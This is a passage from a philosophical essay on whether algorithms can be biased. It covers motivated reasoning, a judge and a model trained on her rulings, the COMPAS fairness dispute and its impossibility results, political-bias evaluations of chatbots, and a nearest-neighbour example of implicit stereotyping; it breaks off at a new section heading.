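The idea that prejudice is a refusal to learn is older than *On Prejudice* (2025), which quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport. He wrote in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) that a prejudgement becomes a prejudice only if new knowledge cannot reverse it. A model with fixed weights goes on giving women low scores however many of them succeed, but this is not a refusal to learn, because nobody has shown it those women's records. MatGPT is more like Solomon before he left home. If its developers retrain it on better records, it will have no motive to explain them away.

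### How wishes affect reasoning

The motive view needs to explain how a wish can distort a judgement, since people can't simply decide to believe what suits them. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews a large body of experiments and proposes an explanation. Kunda counts as a motive any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, whether the wish is only to be right or to reach a particular answer. Someone who wants a particular answer searches her memory for beliefs and rules that support it, and uses them to build a case she thinks would persuade a neutral observer. She doesn't notice that her search was one-sided, or that with a different wish she might have argued the opposite just as well. Kunda calls this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from two other psychologists.

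In one experiment, researchers led some people to think introversion was desirable and others to think extraversion was, then asked them all to recall their own behaviour. Those who had learned to admire introversion recalled more occasions when they had been introverted. But when the researchers chose people already known to be introverts or extraverts, the extraverts always described themselves as more outgoing than the introverts did, whichever trait they had learned to admire.

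Wishes also affect how hard people look for flaws. Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little. Men showed no such difference, and neither did women when the article described the risk as mild. The comparison with men is useful because they presumably had much the same beliefs about coffee as the women and differed mainly in having nothing to fear.

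A famous study of views on capital punishment is less conclusive. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study finding that it deterred crime and another finding that it did not. Each side found more faults in the study that contradicted its view, such as too small a sample, and the two sides ended up further apart. But Kunda notes that prior beliefs, without any motive, could have made the unwelcome result seem less plausible to each side.

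A wish can even improve someone's reasoning. In another experiment, people had to estimate the chance that a car in an accident was green. Suppose that 15 per cent of the cars in town are green, the rest are blue, and a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time says that the car was green. Out of 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly report 12 green cars and wrongly report 17 blue ones as green, so the chance that the car really was green is 12/29, or about 41 per cent. Most people ignore the base rate (here, 15 per cent) and give a much higher answer. But people asked to answer as the green-car company's lawyer correctly used the base rate, and gave considerably lower estimates when it was low. Kunda points out that the experiment could not show whether they had searched for a rule that would help their client or had just thought harder.

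More recent work supports the general picture but not every part of it. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, report that people remember welcome information better than unwelcome information, but the effect is small on average and varies a lot between studies. One reason may be that people sometimes need to remember an awkward fact to argue against it. The clearest evidence is about evaluation, where people judge the same research more favourably if they like its result.

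The problem with the capital punishment study remains, because people often want their existing beliefs to be true. Celniker and Ditto (2024) tried to separate beliefs from wishes. They asked participants whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them judge the methods of an invented study. Only some participants knew the study's result. Both prior beliefs and wishes contributed to biased judgements. Hutmacher and colleagues call this a first step, since someone may believe a policy works because they want it to.

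### A judge and a model of her rulings

Suppose a judge hears homeowners' lawsuits against roofers over leaks, and tells no one that her cousin owns one of the roofing firms. When the evidence is evenly balanced, she rules for her cousin's firm 80% of the time and for other roofers 50% of the time. A software company trains a model on her rulings, using case files that name the firm but don't mention that her cousin owns it. In evenly balanced cases, the model gives the cousin's firm a 0.8 chance of winning and other roofers a 0.5 chance. Other courts begin to treat these figures as recommendations.

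To find out whether a wish is affecting people's reasoning, Kunda recommends giving the same message to people who want opposite conclusions, or opposite messages to people who want the same one. For the judge, this means changing her stake while keeping the evidence fixed. She could learn, for example, that an insurer will pay any damages in full, at no cost to her cousin. This would remove her stake without giving her any information about the roof. It is a better test than having the cousin sell the firm to a stranger, which might also give her a reason to doubt the firm's work, because she knows that her cousin is careful and knows nothing about the stranger. If she has been trying to save her cousin money, she should find for the firm about five times in ten once she knows about the insurance. The model receives the same file as before and still gives 0.8, and it will do so until someone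 retrains it on other rulings or alters its weights.

If the cousin opens a second, uninsured firm under a new name, the judge favours it from the first case, but the model has no data on that name and gives it 0.5.

A model can imitate part of the judge's behaviour. If the files had recorded which firms were insured, and the judge had favoured her cousin only in uninsured cases, the model could have learned to do the same and would have passed the insurance test. But suppose the judge and her cousin then quarrel, which they never did in the years the records cover. The judge may immediately start ruling against the firm. The model will keep favouring the firm, because it has learned a pattern in her rulings and does not share the affection that produced them.

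The test can also miss a motive. According to Kunda, people construct new beliefs to support the conclusions they want. After ten years of finding reasons to favor her cousin, the judge may sincerely believe that the firm does excellent work, and news about an insurer would not change that belief. A shift in judgment is therefore good evidence of a current motive, but an earlier motive may have shaped the judgment even if it does not shift.

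The two biases differ first in their causes. The judge's affection for her cousin influences each ruling as she makes it. The model's scores depend on rulings that she made years ago, and they would stay the same if she died. Her wish is still part of their history, so it is natural to say that the model has *her* bias. Garcia's theory allows something similar. In a passage quoted in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, an action is racist in a "derivative and weaker sense" if it stems from a belief that someone holds because she dislikes people of a certain race. The model's case is even more derivative, since the model lacks the dislike and arguably the belief as well.

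The two biases also work in different ways and affect different people. The judge can help her cousin in ways that no ruling records, for instance by scheduling a hearing when the homeowner's expert is abroad, and she would do the same for his daughter. The model can only produce scores, but if the cousin's firm is small, family-owned and based in the north of the county, the model may also raise the scores of other small northern firms, which the judge has no wish to help. A model used in fifty courts can also favour the cousin in all of them, even where the judges have never heard of him.

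Concealment is where the motive matters most. The judge has to justify each ruling, to herself as well as to others. She may reject one homeowner's claim because he complained too late, and overlook the same delay when it is a different roofer who would benefit. Each ruling looks reasonable on its own, and the pattern appears only when someone compares them. The model's bias may also go unnoticed, but nothing in the model is working to hide it. An auditor can submit the same file twice with only the firm's name changed and compare the scores. Nobody can do that with the judge, who would remember the case. (Language models do produce reasons for their answers, and researchers have begun to test whether those reasons can be trusted.)

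Finally, one can argue with the judge. This may not work, because a clever person who wants a conclusion is good at finding objections, but Kunda's evidence suggests that strong arguments still persuade such people. Hutmacher and colleagues add that people reason in a less one-sided way when they have an incentive to be accurate. Arguments about fairness would have no effect on the roofing model, because its only input is case files. Both the judge and the model will decide against the firm if the evidence is bad enough, the judge because she can no longer find a plausible excuse and the model because the other numbers in the file outweigh the firm's name. A bias that shows up mainly in close cases could therefore be of either kind.

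### Whose goal a bias gets in the way of

Another way to tie bias to what somebody wants is to define it by a goal it frustrates. In *… What's a Bias, Again?*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a bias as a certain kind of obstacle to "our goal of obtaining truth". Many obstacles don't qualify, such as the cost of information or a lack of computing power. Biases come from the shape of the mental machinery that all humans share. He calls errors that come from someone's particular beliefs "mistakes" instead, and also excludes errors that come from the customs someone grew up with.

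On this view, Plato's ignorance of general relativity did not make him biased. If he thought philosophers would make the best kings because he was a philosopher himself, and this came from a universal human instinct for self-promotion, his belief would be a bias. The same belief would not be a bias if he held it because his father had taught him that everyone has a duty to promote their own profession.

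This definition gives unexpected results for the evaluators of Mary's file. If Mr T absorbed his opinion of women from the people around him, he is mistaken but not biased. MatGPT learned to give women low scores from its records, much as a person absorbs customs, so its low scores would not be a bias either. K-means neglects small, distant groups because of the method itself, which is closer to what Yudkowsky means by bias. However, he was writing about human minds and did not offer the definition as a way to classify software.

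It also matters whose goal counts. A rock in a river is an obstacle to a canoeist, but not to the river. If the roofing model has a goal, it is to match the judge's rulings, since its training reduced the mismatch between those rulings and its scores. By that measure 0.8 is exactly right, because the cousin's firm won eight times in ten. The score is an obstacle for someone who wants to know whether the roofer did a bad job, but not for a lawyer who only wants to predict how this judge will rule.

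Yudkowsky's definition does not show that a model is biased only through us, because a person's bias need not obstruct that person's own goals either. A propagandist who has stopped caring about the truth is still biased. So the "our" in the definition has to include people other than the one who is biased, and if the rest of us can supply the goal of truth for the propagandist, we can supply it for the model. The definition may show that nobody would talk about bias if nobody cared about truth, but it does not show that the biased thing has to care about anything.

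### Bias that nobody wants

The strongest objection to the motive view is that much human bias has no motive. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people whose number was 10 and 45 per cent among those whose number was 65. They called this effect anchoring. It also appears when people produce the starting number themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median answer was 512 among those who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order.

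Nobody has a stake in what the product of the first eight numbers is. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the biases they studied were not due to wishful thinking or to payoffs distorting judgement, and that several of the errors persisted when people were rewarded for correct answers. In the United Nations experiment, for example, paying people for accuracy did not reduce the anchoring effect.

Prejudice may not need a motive either. Begby, in *The Epistemology of Prejudice*, argues that Solomon could keep his belief at university without mishandling any evidence, because he probably believes only that women are worse than men at abstract thinking on average, and would expect to meet exceptions there. Suppose he thinks that men average 100 on some test and women 90, with the same spread of 15 points, and that the university takes everyone above 120. About 9 per cent of men and 2 per cent of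 women would then qualify, so he would expect roughly one student in five to be a woman, and all of these women to be very able.

This works only as long as Solomon doesn't count how many of the students are women. If half are, and equal numbers of men and women applied, his belief has led him to expect the wrong result. Begby anticipates a similar objection and replies that Solomon could decide the gap is smaller than he thought and still believe there is one. He would then have responded correctly to his evidence and would still, in Begby's view, be prejudiced.

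Basu describes a waiter, Spencer, whose belief isn't false. He expects black diners to tip less than white ones, and cites studies which found that on average they do. He says he bears them no ill will. Basu grants that most people who talk like Spencer do have false beliefs or ill will, but thinks that someone with neither could exist and that his belief would still wrong the diner. Like MatGPT, Spencer draws a conclusion about one person from a pattern in a group.

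Ms O is the hardest case for the motive view to explain. She has no wish to exclude Mary and would be embarrassed to learn that her scores for women were low, yet most people would readily call her biased.

A defender can reply that all of these people are simply in error, since the students were hurried, Solomon was misinformed, and Ms O has a bad habit, much like the referee's poor eyesight. Reserving the stronger word has some merit. Lawrence Blum, whom Basu discusses, argued that people had overused "racism" until it lost its force, and that lesser wrongs needed names of their own. The same could be said of "bias". But Tommie Shelby answered that small wrongs add up to a heavy burden for the people who keep suffering them, and that using the strong word reminds everyone of this. Blum himself later accepted that several different racial ills could count as racist. The reply also has a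 serious drawback, since much of what psychologists have studied as bias since the 1970s would not be bias in the full sense.

The defender can also reply that Ms O may not want to exclude women, but her habit might survive only because she doesn't care enough to check it. Some of the experiments in Kunda's review support this. People who expected to be evaluated, or to have to justify their judgements, relied less on ethnic stereotypes when they graded essays. They were also less prone to anchoring, which suggests that effort may help even though Tversky and Kahneman's payoffs did not reduce the effect. One could test the reply by telling Ms O that she will have to defend every rejection before a committee. If her scores for women then rise, a lack of care was part of the cause, and Garcia's list of attitudes includes too little concern.

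Her scores may well stay the same, because Kunda also reports that some biases persist however much people want to be accurate. If they do, the defender has to call her habit an error after all, and say that of two evaluators with the same habit and scores, only the careless one is biased. This is reasonable if "biased" is purely a criticism of a person's character, but Mary's letter would be the same from either evaluator.

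Once slight concern and indifference count as motives, it is also no longer obvious why MatGPT should be exempt, since it has no concern for Mary at all. A defender can answer that indifference is a failing only in something that could have cared, just as a stone isn't blind although it cannot see. This is a good answer, but it changes the view, because the difference between Ms O and MatGPT is now her ability to care about Mary, whether or not any wish of hers affected the score.

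## Which standard a model is measured against

People can check MatGPT's scores without first settling whether it could care about Mary, but they have to choose a standard, and a model can pass by one and fail by another.

Suppose a program that predicts the next word of a text is given "The surgeon said that". In its training texts, the next word is "he" 90 per cent of the time and "she" the other 10 per cent, while 70 per cent of the country's surgeons are men. During training, the program's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest, at 0.33, when the program gives "he" a probability of 0.9. It would be 0.44 at 0.7 and 0.69 at 0.5. So 0.9 is exactly right by the training objective, but as an estimate of the share of surgeons who are men, it is 20 percentage points too high. If the program is helping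 someone write about a surgeon and has no information about the surgeon's sex, equal treatment arguably requires 0.5.

If an engineer lowers the program's estimate of the probability that the surgeon is a man to 0.7, the estimate moves closer to the actual share of surgeons who are men but further from the share in the texts it was trained on. The program still rates the surgeon as more likely to be a man.

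Real software picks up such patterns. In an earlier paper on algorithmic bias, Johnson describes a study by Caliskan and colleagues (2017) of a program trained on 840 billion words from the internet. The program linked typically female names with family more than with careers, and typically male names with science and mathematics more than with art. It had learned how people use these words, as it was designed to. An association between a name and the word "family" is neither true nor false until somebody uses it for something, such as ranking job applicants.

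Engineers sometimes deliberately depart from one standard to meet another. Varoquaux gives the example of self-driving cars, whose training data contain very few accidents, so developers sometimes add simulated driving to supply more. The combined data misrepresent ordinary traffic but prepare the car better for emergencies.

### The dispute over COMPAS

The best-known dispute about standards concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. The scores come from a questionnaire that covers prior arrests, employment, housing and similar matters, but not race. American courts use COMPAS in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole.

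In 2016 reporters at ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up which defendants the police had arrested for a new offence within two years. They treated scores of 5 and above as "higher risk". ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports the following results.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
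| Low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

The first row gives the false positive rate, the second the false negative rate and the third the positive predictive value. ProPublica concluded from the first two that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Those who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have a higher-risk score.

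Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was not biased, because its predictions were about equally reliable for both groups. The third row supports this. If anything, a higher-risk score was right slightly more often for black defendants. Flores and colleagues added that at each score from 1 to 10, roughly the same percentage of black and white defendants reoffended. ProPublica answered that this might satisfy judges, but that things look very different to defendants whom the tool wrongly classifies as future criminals.

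*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later identified a mistake in the construction of the data that had inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The predictive values in the third row are therefore too high, because they depend on the proportion of reoffenders in the data. The mistake hardly affects the false positive rates, which concern only people who did not reoffend, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

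### Why both sides could be right

Both sides could have been right about the numbers. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 defendants, and 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second will reoffend. The tool flags 80 per cent of the reoffenders in each group, and in each group 80 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

In the first group the tool flags 40 of the 50 reoffenders. They make up 80 per cent of the people it flags, so it also flags 10 of the 50 people who won't reoffend, or 20 per cent. In the second group it flags 16 of the 20 reoffenders, who are again 80 per cent of the people it flags, so it also flags 4 of the 80 people who won't reoffend, or 5 per cent. Someone who won't reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group, although the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags are correct equally often.

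Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general relation:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and FNR is the false negative rate. In the example, (1 − PPV)/PPV is 0.25, since there is one false flag for every four correct ones, and 1 − FNR is 0.8. Both values are the same for the two groups. But p/(1 − p) is 1 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, which accounts for the whole difference between their false positive rates of 20 and 5 per cent.

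One could equalise the false positive rates by giving up something else. If the tool flagged 16 harmless people in the second group instead of 4, both rates would be 20 per cent, but only half of the people it flagged in that group would reoffend. A judge would then have to take a flag more seriously in the first group than in the second. Alternatively, the tool could lower the first group's rate to 5 per cent and keep its flags 80 per cent reliable, but it would miss 40 of the 50 reoffenders.

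In Broward County, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same predictive values and false negative rates for both groups, this difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was 1.9, because COMPAS also flagged 72 per cent of the black defendants who reoffended but only 52 per cent of the white defendants who did.

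How much this matters depends on what happens to people who are flagged. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives people rated high-risk the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. If the difference is 12 months, members of the first group who would not reoffend serve an average of 2.4 extra months because of false flags, compared with 0.6 in the second group. Some courts instead use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A false flag then benefits the person flagged, and the reoffenders the tool misses are the ones with a complaint.

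### What the impossibility results prove

Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ between two groups, a tool whose flags are equally reliable in both can't also have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in both. An exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, since its false positive rate is zero in each group.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores between 0 and 1. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration within groups, requires that 60 per cent of the people in each group who get a score of 0.6 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second and third require that the average score be the same in both groups among people who reoffend, and also among people who don't. A method can meet all three only if it predicts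 perfectly or the base rates are equal.

The reason takes only a few lines. Call the average score of reoffenders y and the average score of everyone else x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

In the example, this gives x = 1 − y for the first group and x = 0.25 × (1 − y) for the second. If x and y are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when y is 1 and x is 0, which means every reoffender gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets 0.

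Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that even meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Their proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so a panel of judges who wrote down probabilities would face the same limits as COMPAS.

They concluded that outside these special cases any set of risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". Johnson drew the stronger-sounding conclusion that no program is unbiased "in this sense", meaning by all three conditions at once. That follows from the theorem, but the theorem doesn't show that every program is biased in a sense anyone should object to, because it doesn't establish that fairness requires all three conditions. Chouldechova herself calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

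### Hedden's coins and the replies

Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the statistical criteria are not requirements of fairness. He imagines people who are each randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no method could be expected to do better. It is hard to see how the algorithm could be unfair to anyone because of their room.

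Suppose room A has twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125, while room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4. If the coins land in proportion to their labels, each room has ten heads among its twenty people, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 3 in 10 in room A and 4 in 10 in room B, and the false negative rate is 1 in 10 in A and 4 in 10 in B. A prediction of heads is right 75 per cent of the time in A and 60 per cent in B. Hedden goes through eleven proposed criteria of fairness and finds that the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups.

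This is because room A has clearer cases. Most of room B's coins are close to fair, so any predictor will make more mistakes in room B. A group's error rates depend on who is in the group as well as on how the algorithm treats them. In the earlier example, the police could lower the first group's false positive rate from 20 to 5 per cent by arresting 150 more harmless people whom the tool would never flag. The rate would then be 10 out of 200, but nobody in the group would be better off. In a talk abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel warns that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it was meant to protect.

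Hedden also has to explain what it means for an algorithm to be unfair to people because of their group. He considers defining this by the agent's reasons, but doubts that algorithms have any. He suggests instead that membership in the group must cause or explain the treatment. Like the motive view, this definition requires more than a comparison of error rates, but the algorithm doesn't need to have motives.

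Hedden's case seems to me a conclusive counterexample to the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. Hedden points out that race, unlike the room a person is in, affects how people live and what their records contain, and he allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness. According to a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, one reply argues that his case doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use. A coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, while a tool like COMPAS has to estimate a person's risk from data about similar people. On this view, some of the criteria Hedden rejects may still be necessary for such systems.

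In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) criticises calibration, the one criterion that Hedden does not reject. Its defenders hold that a calibrated score "means the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to, but everyone belongs to many groups. In ProPublica's data, 61 per cent of the men whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 per cent of the women did. A high score can therefore be about equally reliable for black and white defendants and still overstate the risk for women of both races. Hu points out that only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group, because for any other predictor one can define a group of exactly the people it got wrong.

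This is a good objection to the claim that calibration by race tells a judge what a particular woman's score means. It is weaker against someone who only wants to know whether a tool treats races differently, and the people a tool misjudges don't need protection as a group. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* rejects calibration as a requirement for another reason. People don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, so it is hard to see why it should make an algorithm unfairly biased.

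According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Babic and Johnson King ask whether those who use a tool care equally about each group, and treat different ratios of false positives to false negatives as a sign that they don't. COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. But the rooms show that these ratios can differ even when nobody cares more about one group, so a difference is at most a reason to investigate. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it for that group without unreasonable losses elsewhere. Applying this test requires knowing what other models were possible. In *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, Nielsen and Stewart (2024) weaken calibration to a condition called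 Spanning, which is compatible with equal error rates even in nontrivial cases. The conflict between calibration and equal error rates therefore depends partly on how strictly the conditions are stated, though a court would still need a reason to prefer the weaker one.

The encyclopedia also observes that the principle of treating like cases alike, which is close to Kelly's symmetry, supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. If two people count as alike when they will later behave the same way, the tool should treat them alike, and unequal false positive rates look biased. If they count as alike when they have the same score, they should be equally likely to reoffend, and COMPAS does reasonably well.

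### Political bias in language models

Companies that test chatbots for political bias also have to choose a standard. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses objectivity. Its test has about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model grades the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. An answer scores higher if it dismisses the user's view, amplifies it, presents political opinions as the chatbot's own, covers only one side, or refuses to answer without a good reason.

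OpenAI found little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, with charged liberal questions having the largest effect. Its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.138 and 0.107. The rubric is so strict that even the answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) measures models against a symmetry standard, even-handedness. Its testers wrote 1,350 pairs of requests that approach the same topic from opposing sides, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. A grading model checked whether the two responses were equally helpful, detailed and well supported. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent of cases, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude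 Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66.

The ranking of models changes with the measure. When Anthropic counted how often a response acknowledged the opposing view, Opus 4.1 came first with 46 per cent, and Llama 4, at 31, was close to Grok 4 at 34. The two companies' standards can also give different results for the same chatbot. A chatbot that volunteered its political opinions to everybody would lose marks under OpenAI's standard, but it might do well on Anthropic's main measure if it helped both sides equally.

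Both companies used their own models as graders, and the graders could be biased too. Anthropic repeated part of its test with GPT-5 as the grader, and the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent among human graders. This doesn't show that the graders are right, because two models trained on similar texts could share a slant. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* also reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but hadn't done what the user asked. The two graders disagreed most over Llama 4.

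A model can be even-handed and still mislead. Suppose burglaries have halved, and one user asks for an essay arguing that they have halved while another asks for one arguing that they have doubled. If the two essays are equally persuasive, the model has been even-handed, but the second essay is misleading. Anthropic also wants its models to be accurate, but this test wasn't designed to measure accuracy.

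The US government has adopted both kinds of standard. The White House budget office's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas". The principles conflict if neutrality means treating both parties equally and one party's official position is false. They can be reconciled if neutrality applies only to questions the facts don't settle, but someone then has to decide which questions those are.

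The neutrality principle also forbids developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgements, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. This part of the standard depends on the developers' motives. If two models gave identical partisan answers, one because its developers wanted them and the other because of its training texts, only the first model's developers would have broken this rule.

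Neither principle, as worded, specifies a scale or a passing score. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that companies must measure and disclose their models' political bias themselves. The Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff in May that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. Companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected to a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. The disputed points included the "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that on 1 October the agency issued a policy for immediate use that took account of some of the comments.

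Another standard is what users perceive. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as leaning left. A small change to the instructions made many of the models seem more neutral to users, and more users trusted them. This standard is useful to a company that wants trust. But people see less bias in what they already agree with, so if the whole public moved to the left, the same answers would seem more neutral.

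### Whether some standards are the right ones

Whether a model is biased depends on the standard it is measured against, just as a clock set to Paris time is right in Paris and an hour fast in London. But the use of a model can determine which standard applies, as someone catching a train in London needs London time. A company therefore can't show that its model is unbiased for a particular use merely by finding some standard that the model meets.

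In the same way, the task often settles which standard matters. The model of the 1990s admissions committees, for example, suited a historian but not an admissions office. If someone wants to know what share of surgeons are men, fitting the texts does not justify the predictor's answer of 0.9. A company that chose its standard after seeing the results could pick one that excused its model's errors.

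COMPAS is harder because the two standards bear on the same decision. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari hold that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their race or other morally arbitrary traits. Under this principle, the right comparison depends on what justifies detaining someone. If the justification is that he would reoffend, then all those who wouldn't reoffend are equal in the relevant respect, and ProPublica was right to compare their chances of being falsely flagged. If the justification is the risk that a court can reasonably estimate from the evidence, then people with the same estimated risk are equal in that respect, and Northpointe's comparison is closer to the right one.

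I find the second more plausible for reading a score, because no court knows who will reoffend. But it doesn't explain to a defendant why harmless people like him should bear so many more of the mistakes. Both complaints could rest on genuine norms, in Kelly's sense. If they do, the impossibility results mean that a court with an imperfect tool and unequal base rates will violate one of them, much as someone who has made two incompatible promises will break one. Both norms would still bind the court, and it would still have to decide which violation is worse.

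Both sides also used new arrests to measure reoffending, which raises the same problem as with the college supervisors who marked northerners down. If half of each group in the example actually reoffended, but the police caught every reoffender in the first group and only two in five in the second, the arrest rates would be exactly 50 and 20 per cent. A tool calibrated to arrests would then understate the second group's risk of committing a crime, and no one could detect this from ProPublica's table or Northpointe's reply.

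A general-purpose chatbot has many uses, and they call for different standards. A voter who asks whether burglaries have fallen needs the truth, even if it embarrasses one party. A student who asks for the best case on each side of a debate needs both sides treated evenly, and a campaign worker who asks for a speech wants only one side. A single score for political bias averages over these uses, and two companies can rank the same models differently without either being wrong.

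## How a model can act on a stereotype that nobody wrote into it

COMPAS doesn't receive a defendant's race, but Johnson points out that its other inputs together correlate with race. In a 2020 paper subtitled *On the Implicit Biases of Social Technology*, she uses a much simpler program to show how a model can treat people according to a stereotype that appears nowhere in its code. She also argues that human minds may work the same way.

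### The five nearest neighbours

Johnson's program classifies people as good or bad with computers. Suppose it has records of nine people. Those aged 20, 25, 30, 35 and 68 are good with computers, and those aged 62, 66, 70 and 74 are bad. To classify someone new, the program finds the five people in its records closest in age and gives the new person the label that most of them have. Computer scientists call this method k-nearest neighbours, where k is the number of people the program compares the new person against.

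The next person is a woman of 67. Her five nearest neighbours are aged 62, 66, 68, 70 and 74. Only the 68-year-old is good with computers, so the program classes the 67-year-old as bad with computers by four votes to one.

The code contains a subtraction, a sorting step and a count, and no rule about old people. Johnson uses the same method to tell skis from snowboards by their length and width. But if we run the program on every possible age, it classes everyone under 50 as good with computers and everyone over 50 as bad with them. A programmer with a low opinion of the over-50s could have written that rule in one line, and the two programs would give the same answers. The program even classes the 68-year-old as bad with computers, although its own records list that person as good with them.

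The result also depends on the number of voters, which the programmer chose. If the programmer had set it to nine, everyone in the records would vote on each new person, and the program would class every new person as good by five votes to four.

Johnson describes three ways in which such records could arise. The programmer might have collected them at a library on a day when teenagers were teaching care home residents to use social media, so that she met unusually skilled young people and unusually unskilled old ones. Whoever labelled the records might have marked old people as bad with computers when they weren't. Or the records might be a fair sample from a society in which old people really are worse with computers, perhaps because of how that society has treated them. Johnson thinks the third arguably explains many real cases.

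### Three colleagues and a video call

Johnson calls a bias "truly implicit" when a system behaves as if it contained a stereotype but nothing in the system represents that stereotype. Psychologists usually call a bias implicit when the person isn't aware of it, though she may still have a stored belief that she can't bring to mind. A truly implicit bias involves no such belief, so neither introspection nor a perfect brain scan would find one.

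To show that people could have such biases, Johnson imagines colleagues who help Jan, an elderly academic, join a Zoom interview. One explains that Jan is elderly and that elderly people are bad with computers. Another also notices Jan's age and concludes that Jan needs help, but can't say why, and says she believes elderly people are as good with computers as anyone else. She may unconsciously believe otherwise, or she may be comparing Jan with people she has met, much as the program compares a new person with its records. If she is making that comparison, no belief about the elderly plays any part.

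The third colleague doesn't consider Jan's age. He knows that she trusts Fox News and concludes that she is bad with computers. Since the median age of Fox News viewers was 65, he will mostly offer help to older people. He might never notice this, and he has no opinion about the elderly that anyone could correct.

The example shows that a mind could be biased without representing a stereotype, but not that any mind is. But the two explanations of the second colleague make somewhat different predictions. Suppose we add three people to the program's records, aged 65, 67 and 69, who are all good with computers. The woman of 67 now has four neighbours who are good with computers and one who is bad, so the program changes its verdict. The one-line rule about the over-50s would not change. If the second colleague stopped offering help soon after meeting a few old people who were good with computers,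 this would be some evidence that she had been comparing cases, although people also give up beliefs when they meet exceptions.

Johnson claims that a bias can arise from the same kind of process in humans and machines, and that this process doesn't require a wish. She doesn't conclude that their biases are alike in every respect. She allows that feelings might turn out to be essential to human biases, and that machines might be incapable of having any. Theories of blame might also give reasons to treat the two differently.

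### Deleting the sensitive feature

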